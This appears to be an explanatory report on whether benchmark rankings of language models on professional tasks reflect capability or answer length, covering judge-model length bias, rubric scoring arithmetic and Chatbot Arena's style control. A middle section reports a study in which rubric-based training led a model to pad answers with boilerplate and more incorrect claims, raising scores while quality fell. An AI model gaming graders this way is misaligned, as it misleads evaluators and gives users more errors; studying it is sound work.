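# Do benchmark rankings of language models on professional tasks reflect capability or output length?

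## What are these rankings, and where does answer length enter?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers give the tasks to several models and publish a ranking of the models by average score. When a task has one right answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a simple program can score it. Benchmarks of professional work use tasks like those that doctors, lawyers, planners and researchers do for a living. The answers are free text, from a paragraph to several thousand words long, so a person or another model has to read and score them. Longer answers tend to get higher scores, and models differ widely in how much they write. A model may therefore rank high because it knows and chooses the right things, or partly because it writes more.

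### Tasks with no single correct answer

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests clinical advice by giving models real laboratory reports to interpret. In one case, the patient has a fatty liver linked to metabolic disease. Two competent doctors would write different answers, but a good answer picks out the results that matter, estimates the risk of liver scarring, names the guideline behind the estimate and recommends what to do next.

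In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave models the court files of American civil rights lawsuits, often dozens of documents, and asked for a summary like those legal experts write for a public archive. Each summary should give the filing date and the remedy sought, but much of the rest is a matter of judgment.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the planning done by a military staff, the officers who prepare a commander's decisions. The model receives ten to twelve documents on an invented crisis, in one case an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. It then writes a brief that sets out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Two briefs can both be sound even if they differ in wording, order and emphasis.

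A weak answer to a task like these often leaves things out without saying anything false. About six in ten of the requirements that models missed in MA-Bench were plain omissions, and Dou and colleagues also found that models omit more than they invent. When omission is the usual fault, the easiest way to fix an answer is to write more, whether or not that helps the reader.

### Four ways of grading free text

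An older method counts the words and short runs of words that an answer shares with an expert's reference text. A longer answer will contain more of the reference, some of it by chance. Dividing the count by the answer's length biases the score towards short answers instead. Dou and colleagues describe how researchers who evaluate summaries have moved from counting shared words to comparing facts.

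In a head-to-head comparison, a grader reads two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Models are ranked by their share of wins over many questions. The grader may be a person or a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Length affects the ranking if the grader mistakes it for thoroughness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this effect using pairs with a known better answer. It subtracts the judge's accuracy when the better answer is shorter from its accuracy when the better answer is longer. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 percentage points. People also prefer longer answers, though less strongly. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the preference for longer responses was 12.9% among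 human raters and 17.3% among judge models.

A judge model can also give a single answer an overall mark, say from 1 to 10, without comparing it to other answers or using an itemised standard. An answer that seems rich can get a higher mark. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example from a network control room, where such a judge might score a long, vague troubleshooting guide above the one precise command that clears the fault. But length and mark barely correlated when a judge model marked answers about polymer design in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026). The correlation was at most 0.15, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of small models trained for the task, but did not earn higher marks for the extra length.

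Many benchmarks of professional work use a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria, each worth points. For example, one criterion in *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, is that the answer should advise the user to discuss the case with an oncologist. Each criterion in that benchmark is worth up to ten points, and the grader gives all or nothing wherever possible. An answer earns points for each positive criterion it meets and loses points for each mistake named in a negative criterion, such as presenting an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as confirmed fact in a planning brief. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example with three positive criteria worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one negative criterion worth −9. A brief that meets the two heavier criteria and avoids the mistake earns 14 of 16 points, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the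 mistake earns 16 − 9 = 7 points, or 0.44.

A rubric can favor longer answers even if the judge does not, because an answer that contains more has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) makes this point about HealthBench, the company's rubric-based health benchmark, and adds that the extra text may also be valuable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives only weak evidence that negative criteria counteract this effect, though one would expect them to, since each added claim is another chance to make a mistake. In its experiment, a model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training on rubric scores. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to criteria that require something to be absent. These correlations do not establish a cause.

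A checklist is simpler than a rubric because it uses one fixed list of items, such as filing date or remedy sought, for every summary of a given kind. As with a rubric, a long summary has more chances to cover the items, unless the score also penalizes material that the expert left out.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much a written standard constrains judges, using open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the itemised criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well left the judges with little more than an overall impression to mark by. Their agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference, and the marks rose by 7.4% of full marks.

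### Precision, recall and F1

Graders who compare a summary with an expert's version fact by fact need to count both the expert's facts that the summary included and the facts it added. Precision is the share of the summary's facts that also appear in the expert's version. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the summary contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

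Suppose the expert's summary of a lawsuit contains ten facts. One model writes a short summary with five facts, all of which are in the expert's summary. Another writes a long one with twenty facts, nine of which are in the expert's summary.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | 5 | 20 |
| Facts shared with the expert | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.90 |
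| F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The long summary scores much higher on recall but slightly lower on F1. If it had contained only sixteen facts, with the same nine matches, its F1 would have been 0.69, the higher of the two. A true and useful fact also lowers precision if the expert left it out.

Length can still affect an F1 score. Padding that states no facts changes none of the three numbers, but extra facts do change them. Adding a fact raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching the expert's version is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, a model gains on average by including any fact with a better than 30% chance of matching, which is probably a lower threshold than an editor would use.

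### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. For example, five models might rank A, B, C, D, E by score and B, A, C, E, D by answer length, longest first. Every model except C differs by one place between the two lists. Spearman's version squares these differences in rank and adds them up, which gives 4, and then applies the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. The result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version compares pairs of models. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists and two are not, so the result is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two versions are not directly comparable, so a Kendall figure of 0.6 does not indicate weaker agreement than a Spearman figure of 0.8.

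Studies of answer length use rank correlation in two ways. One is to compare length with score, where a high value is reason to suspect that length affects the ranking. The other is to compare the rankings before and after correcting for length, where a high value means that the order stayed mostly the same. First place can still change hands, which is the change readers care about most. If the top two of five models swap places, Spearman's correlation is still 0.9, and with twenty models it is above 0.99.

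Estimates based on only a few models are also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues compared how ten models ranked on two kinds of clinical task and found a correlation of 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.73. That interval includes everything from moderate reversal of the rankings to strong agreement.

### Answer length and reasoning length

Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. The grader usually doesn't see this reasoning, and developers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Answer length here means the length of the final answer alone, in characters or words.

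Reasoning length and answer length can change separately. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working the model does. At high effort, its reasoning grew from 24 to 3,533 tokens, while its briefs grew only from 2,260 to 2,375 words and its score rose from 0.459 to 0.467. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, however, the same change lengthened the briefs from 1,584 to 2,321 words and raised the score from 0.338 to 0.417. Comparing effort settings therefore does not always hold answer length constant, and a gain that appears to come from more reasoning may coincide with a much longer answer.

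### Three explanations for one pattern

If three models write answers of 300, 600 and 900 words and score 40, 50 and 60 points respectively, the pattern has at least three possible explanations.

Longer answers may score higher for any of three reasons. First, the grader may reward padding. A 900-word answer then contains nothing useful that a 300-word answer lacks, and the ranking is an artefact of the grading. Second, longer answers may cover more of what the task asks for, such as a drug interaction or a court ruling that the short answer missed. The extra points are then for real content, although a model can also earn them by listing everything that might be relevant, which a busy clinician may not want to read. Third, more capable models may write more because they have more to say, in which case the ranking is right and length is a by-product of ability.

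Each account yields the same three points on a graph and the same rank correlation of 1. They can also all be true at once, in different proportions for different models. Telling them apart requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. If padding raises scores, cutting the filler from an answer should lower its score. If coverage raises scores, cutting filler should have no effect, but cutting substance should lower the score. If greater ability leads to both longer answers and higher scores, the models should rank in the same order when they all have to write to the same length.

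Lin's examination data show that the correlation between answer length and score can mislead. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of six judge models. But the answers came from two families of models, and although one wrote about 2.3 times as much as the other (some 520 characters against 230), their average marks differed by less than 0.01 of full marks. Nearly the whole range of quality, from 0.790 to 0.934, lay within the terser family, whose answers hardly varied in length. Lin's explanation is that the more complete answer to a given question is both longer and better, so length is a proxy for completeness, and a wordier style alone does not raise the score.

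That is a good reason to distrust the correlation, but the graders may still be biased toward length. With only two families, the averages could also be equal because the wordier family is slightly weaker and graders reward its longer answers enough to make up the difference. The examination answers are also only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not hold for a 3,000-word planning brief.

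Comparing answers of different lengths from the same model rules out differences in ability between models. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same clinical cases, and both models' scores rose with length. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of coverage, because a model asked for detail changes what it includes as well as how much it writes.

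## Why do longer answers score higher?

Padding can raise a score only if graders prefer longer text even when it adds no information. Judge models clearly scored longer answers higher in 2023, but several current ones give padded answers lower scores. Length also raises scores without this preference, because any extra remark may match a rubric criterion and earn points. Models trained on rubric scores therefore learn to write more.

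### Early evidence on people and judge models

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small model write a hundred answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. A pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts matched. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But the longer blog posts may have been better.

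Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with human judges, using a public collection of paired conversations in which people had marked the more helpful one. People also tended to choose the longer conversation. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, and agreed less often when they chose the shorter one. The study's bias score, which is zero if a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The score excludes any length bias that people and judges share, because it measures only how far the judges' preference for length exceeds people's.

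Judge models differed in how often pure padding misled them. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items already on them. This misled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%. GPT-4 could therefore recognize crude padding, even though it favored long blog posts.

Human preferences also shaped the models that benchmarks rank. Developers used people's choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. They then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested this procedure on three datasets and concluded that much of its effect was to make answers longer.

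More recent reward models can favor shorter answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, using pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. One model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one, but only 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Among those four, a model from AllenAI had the largest gap, picking the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose.

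### Information and padding

GPT-4's behavior makes sense if a judge rewards apparent information more than length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that judged quality is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Information mass grows with the number of words.

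The researchers tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a head-to-head benchmark of 805 instructions whose designers have since added a correction for length. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and also judged the comparisons, so its default answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. Answers repeated three times in a row, which made them longer without adding information, won less than 50% of the time. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. When the researchers changed only the amount of detail they asked for, detailed answers beat default answers, which beat concise ones.

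A change of prompt can reorder models without making any of them more capable. Hu and colleagues prompted models to give richly detailed, relevant and logical answers. Llama 3 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.3% to 56.5%, above GPT-4's win rate without the prompt. GPT-3.5 rose from 15.5% to 29.9%, just above the 28.3% that Qwen1.5 72B scored without it. Some of the gain may come from the request for relevance and logic rather than from length.

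The experiments show that GPT-4 gave higher scores to answers that added new material and lower scores to repetitive ones. They can't show whether the new material was useful, because entropy measures how hard text is to predict, and plausible details that the user doesn't need also raise it.

### Judge models since 2025

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the preference for padding directly, using 50 pairs of an answer and the same answer expanded with filler to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. By this measure, three of the five judges preferred the padded text, one was close to neutral and one slightly preferred the concise text.

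Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) got a different result for the same five judges in *Reliability without Validity*, which audited 21 judges. They took real answers from MT-Bench, a general benchmark for chat assistants, and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge.

| Judge model | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length difference and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
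|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two results can both be right. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs have the same content, so even a slight preference for length decides the verdict. Real answers usually differ in quality, so the same preference matters only when the judge finds them about equally good. Still, complete answers tend to be longer, so the scores of a judge that rewards completeness should correlate somewhat with length. A correlation so close to zero suggests that the measure may be missing something. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one judging prompt and one measure, and that their result does not show that the bias is gone.

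*AudioJudge* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. Its judges of spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. The ranking of the systems still stayed largely intact, with a correlation above 0.9, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the preference did not favor particular systems. On professional tasks, some models write several times as much as others, so a preference for longer answers may favor those models.

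All five of Soumik's judges could tell a complete answer from a truncated copy, choosing the complete one in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. They were less reliable when only the formatting differed. Four strongly preferred an answer with markdown headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, whereas two human annotators chose the formatted version in only 57% of a sample of these pairs. If longer answers also have more headings and lists, some of what looks like length bias may be a preference for formatting.

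The newest judges mark padding down. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven judges pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and then padded one of the two with redundant phrases. In one example, a short calculation of the price of a pen gained remarks such as "interestingly enough" and a closing sentence that repeated the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized it. When the clearer answer was padded, each of the five switched its verdict away from that answer in more than 5 of every 100 cases, not counting the verdicts that change when the same prompt is sent twice.

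Many tests would miss this penalty on padding because they pad only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding then picks the better answer and looks accurate. The penalty also may not be a fault, because padding makes a calculation harder to follow. The judging prompt included an instruction to ignore length, so the models may behave differently without it.

Pure padding is therefore unlikely to raise a model's rank much with one of these 2026 judges. It still could if the judge is Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and the answers are otherwise close. However, none of these tests used long professional documents. A model writing a long legal summary or planning brief adds points that might be relevant, which earn generous credit under a rubric, and rarely repeats itself three times.

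### The arithmetic of a rubric

Suppose a rubric has ten positive criteria worth 5 points each and one negative criterion worth −5, and the judge applies them all correctly. A short answer meets six of the positive criteria and avoids the mistake, so it scores 30 of 50 points, or 60%.

The model now adds five loosely relevant statements. Each has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion that the answer has not yet met, and a 2% chance of making the mistake. On average, the additions gain 5 × 0.20 × 5 = 5 points and lose 5 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.5 points, so the expected score rises by 4.5 points, to 34.5 of 50, or 69%. The user has to read all five additions, though on average four of them earn no points.

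An addition to an answer raises the expected score whenever its chance of meeting a criterion times the points for that criterion exceeds its chance of making a mistake times the penalty. Here each addition gains 1 point on average and loses 0.1, so the penalty would have to be ten times as large to cancel the gain. Having more negative criteria has the same effect as having larger penalties. The table assumes that each addition has a 2% chance of triggering each negative criterion.

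| Negative criteria | Expected points gained | Expected points lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 70% |
| One worth −5 | 5 | 0.5 | 69% |
| One worth −10 | 5 | 1 | 68% |
| Three worth −5 each | 5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Five worth −5 each | 5 | 2.5 | 65% |
| Five worth −10 each | 5 | 5 | 60% |

Only the last rubric, whose possible penalties equal all the available points, removes the incentive to add material. In real rubrics, penalties carry much less weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require something to be absent carried 8.6%, which is close to the example with one penalty of 5. In OpenAI's HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%, which is close to the example with three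 penalties of 5. The imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

The 20% and 2% are invented, and the result depends on them. If each addition had a 10% chance of triggering each of three negative criteria, the penalties would outweigh the gains. That might happen in a specialized field where a model has little accurate material to add after its first few points. The gain also shrinks as an answer improves. An answer that already meets nine of the ten criteria has only one left to meet. If each addition has a 5% chance of meeting it, the same five additions raise the score from 90% to about 91%. Extra material can therefore narrow the gap between a weak model that writes a lot and a strong one that writes little.

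A lenient judge makes additions even more likely to earn points, because it can credit them when they don't meet a criterion. The same study compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science answers, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments credited a criterion that the majority rejected, and 4.4% rejected one that the majority credited. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. Some of the false credits went to answers that met only one part of a criterion that had several, and others to answers that touched on the right topic without making the required claim. Loosely relevant additions are likely to produce both kinds of error.

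### Training on rubric scores

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If extra material raises scores on average, the model will learn to add it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as it trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The model's answers nearly tripled in length. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. To control for differences in difficulty between questions, the researchers also compared answers to the same question from eight stages of training. Length correlated with meeting presence criteria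 (0.525) but had almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria (−0.005).

The longer answers contained more of what the rubric writers wanted, though some of the new text was boilerplate. After training, answers met 33.7% of the criteria for specific factual statements, up from 21.1%, and 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, up from 25.6%. The factual criteria carry about half the weight in these rubrics, and they account for nearly half of the total improvement in points. Disclaimers account for about a fifth.

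As training went on, the number of factual claims in an answer rose, and so did the number of incorrect ones. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect claims (0.204), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.008). A patient who reads a longer answer with the same error rate will therefore encounter more mistakes.

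Judges without the rubric saw little to like in the result. Three frontier models rated answers from before and after training on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality rated without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

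The same kind of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The second figure needs some caution because the instructions for the rubric-free ratings included a separate score for conciseness and a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge that followed these instructions would favor the shorter answers to some extent, whatever their content.

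The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors and were not used in training. The answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the benchmark score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. Judges working without rubrics again found the longer answers more complete but less accurate, and their overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. This drop was much smaller than the one on the training rubrics, perhaps because HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding mistakes. A developer who reported only the HealthBench score would still show an improvement of about 45%, even though these judges rated the model's answers slightly worse.

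Writing more raised the score only as long as the additions met real criteria. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge made one model's answers to medical questions 2.8 times as long, while training with the more lenient GPT-4o-mini made a second model's answers 4.1 times as long. On a fixed set of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model with the stricter judge finished at 0.316. The model with the more lenient judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277.

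The researchers stress that these links are correlations, and they ran each training setup only once. Companies rarely publish how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' length comes from training with rubrics. The experiment does show that a model can score higher on a rubric benchmark by becoming wordier, without anyone intending it.

### Length and score in research reports

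The longest answers come from research agents, systems that search the web and write a report on what they find. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial agents on 101 questions, using 2,593 criteria written by people. Some criteria penalize errors, irrelevance and verbosity. A judge model gave full, half or no credit for each criterion.

| Research agent | Mean length in words | Score with half credit | Score without half credit |
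|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 6,270 | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The three systems rank in the same order by score and by length. Half credit can't explain this order. Long reports could earn it by mentioning many things in passing, but it helped Perplexity's short reports the most, by 7.9 points compared with 6.2 for Gemini. With only three systems, the match could be a coincidence, or the better agents may find more and therefore write more.

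Comparing reports by the same agent avoids that problem. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, the correlation between a report's length and its score was about 0.20 to 0.28, and for Perplexity it was lower. A correlation of 0.28 means that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in an agent's scores from one question to another. This may understate the effect of length, because hard questions probably lead to both longer reports and lower scores, which would hide part of any benefit. Similarly, when the researchers in the medical training experiment pooled all the questions, differences in difficulty hid the link between meeting more criteria and making more false claims.

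Sharma and colleagues think longer answers score higher mostly because they contain more real information. A report that draws on a hundred sources has to be long, and the judge checks each criterion separately instead of forming a general impression. They concede that a judge might still grade long reports more leniently on individual criteria, and that only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant could determine whether it does.

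Gemini's longer reports had 111 citations, of which 81% were accurate, while Perplexity's had 31, of which 90% were accurate. That is about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones for Gemini, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity. A rubric that mainly rewards coverage will rank Gemini's report higher, but a lawyer or doctor who has to check every source before relying on it might prefer Perplexity's.

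## How is length taken out of head-to-head preference rankings?

In a head-to-head ranking, each vote is a choice between two answers to the same question. The length of both answers is known, so analysts can add a term for the length difference to the formula that turns votes into ratings. In published rankings, this correction has moved some models by ten places or more, but the strongest models have mostly stayed near the top.

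### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one number, its rating, and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French comparison site.

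Suppose A beats B in two of every three comparisons, and B beats C in three of every four. The odds are 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, which correspond to gaps of 120 and 191 points. A is then 311 points above C, which means odds of 6 to 1. The model predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models although its users compare only some of the pairs.

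Real votes rarely fit together so neatly, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, a procedure known as logistic regression. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses this method rather than updating the ratings after every vote, because the results of updating can depend on the order of the votes.

### Adding a term for length

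The length correction is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

A model's strength is its rating on a different scale, where one unit equals about 174 rating points. The weight w measures how much being longer helps an answer, whichever model wrote it. The regression estimates w and all the strengths together.

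In an invented example, users compare models A and B 200 times. In 100 of these comparisons, both models write 300 words, and A wins 60. In the other 100, A writes 900 words and B writes 300, and A wins 75. Users also compare B with a third model, C, which always writes 300 words. B writes 300 words in each of these 100 comparisons, and C wins 62.

Without a length term, A's 135 wins out of 200 put it 127 points above B, while C is 85 points above B. With the term, the regression can account for A's odds against B being 1.5 to 1 at equal length and 3 to 1 when A wrote three times as much. The length fraction is 0 at equal length and 600 ÷ 1,200 = 0.5 when A wrote three times as much. A weight of 1.39 on that fraction accounts for the doubling of the odds, since 0.5 × 1.39 is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With the length effect removed, A's odds are 1.5 to 1, which is a lead of 70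 points over B.

| Model | Rating without a length term | Rating with a length term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 127 | 70 |
| C | 85 | 85 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

C now ranks above A because the regression attributed 57 of A's points to length. But the calculation doesn't show that A's extra 600 words were padding. A may have written 900 words on exactly those questions where its answer included a drug interaction that B's left out. The votes would look the same, and the correction would remove points that A had earned.

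The method's main weakness is that it fits a regression to whatever answers the models happened to give, and nobody has varied the length while holding the content constant. The length term therefore includes the effect of any quality that tends to come with length, so the regression can overestimate how much voters reward length itself. It can also underestimate this if models ramble when they don't know the answer, because their long answers will then be worse than usual.

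The regression deals with part of the problem by giving each model its own rating, so a model that is both more capable and wordier than its rivals does not by itself raise the weight on length. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that the fit estimates such weights after accounting for stable differences between models. The weight on length therefore depends on how the votes change when a model writes more or less than it usually does against a given opponent. But a model may write more than usual because it has more to say, so the study warns against reading the controlled rating as pure skill.

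### Chatbot Arena in August 2024

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control", which adds four variables to the regression that produces the rankings. These are the differences between the two answers in length in tokens and in the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

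LMSYS divided each difference by the total for the two answers, as in the formula above. A 20-token difference therefore gives a fraction of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the four differences so that their weights are comparable.

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
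| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. When two answers would otherwise be evenly matched, making one of them longer by one unit on the rescaled measure raises its win rate to 56%.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, as the last row shows, the weight on lists more than tripled, even though voters' preferences had not changed. Long answers probably contain more lists, so the list term absorbed some of the effect of length. The length term can absorb the effect of quality in the same way, because no term in the regression measures how good an answer is on a particular question. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

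The table shows how the correction changed the overall rank of seven of the twenty models that LMSYS listed. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
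| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, the most of any model on LMSYS's list. But formatting sometimes changed a model's rank more than length did. Controlling for length alone lowered GPT-4o-mini by two places, and controlling for formatting alone lowered it by five. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with the length control and eight with the formatting control. A model's rating shifts by each feature's weight multiplied by how much its answers differ from its opponents' on that feature, so formatting can matter more than length for a model with unusually plain or ornate formatting, even though the formatting weights are smaller.

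Length mattered more on a subset of hard prompts, which are probably closer to professional work. On those prompts, controlling only for length raised Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and lowered Grok-2-mini from 5th to 12th.

### Does length win votes between equal models?

If length mostly stands in for ability, it should matter less when two models are equally able. Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, tested this on about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes, using eleven features of style and tone to predict the winner. Word count was the strongest predictor. But when the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, its weight fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. Formatting, such as paragraph structure and bullet points, mattered more there.

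The drop is consistent with more capable models writing longer answers. But part of it would appear even if they didn't, because Liu used win rates to identify equally strong models, and win rates already include any votes gained through length. A weaker model that writes long answers can have the same win rate as a stronger model that writes short ones. When the two are compared, the weaker model's advantage in length offsets its disadvantage in ability, so length seems to have little effect. The remaining weight of 0.14 is also not directly comparable to LMSYS's 0.249, because the two regressions measure length differently.

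### How Arena treats length now

The site has since become a company called Arena. Style control was once optional, but it has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate project that uses the same rating method. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction, so readers can see how far any model moves. The company also released the code, in *Arena-Rank*, when it was called LMArena.

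Arena does not apply the correction to every leaderboard by default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In November 2025 Arena added rankings for eight occupational fields, including "medicine and healthcare" and "legal and government". If voters in those fields value length differently from casual users, a weight estimated from all votes would correct the fields' rankings by the wrong amount.

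The same technique now handles other biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, inserted into conversations that users had started with a single model. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the original model, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

The estimated weight on length also varies between groups of votes. *RSI Arena* found a weight of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) in one stage of its voting and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) in another, compared with the 0.249 that LMSYS published in 2024. The two intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference between the stages. A newer comparison platform, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for length and formatting, and adds loading time, which can sway voters without making an answer better.

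### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

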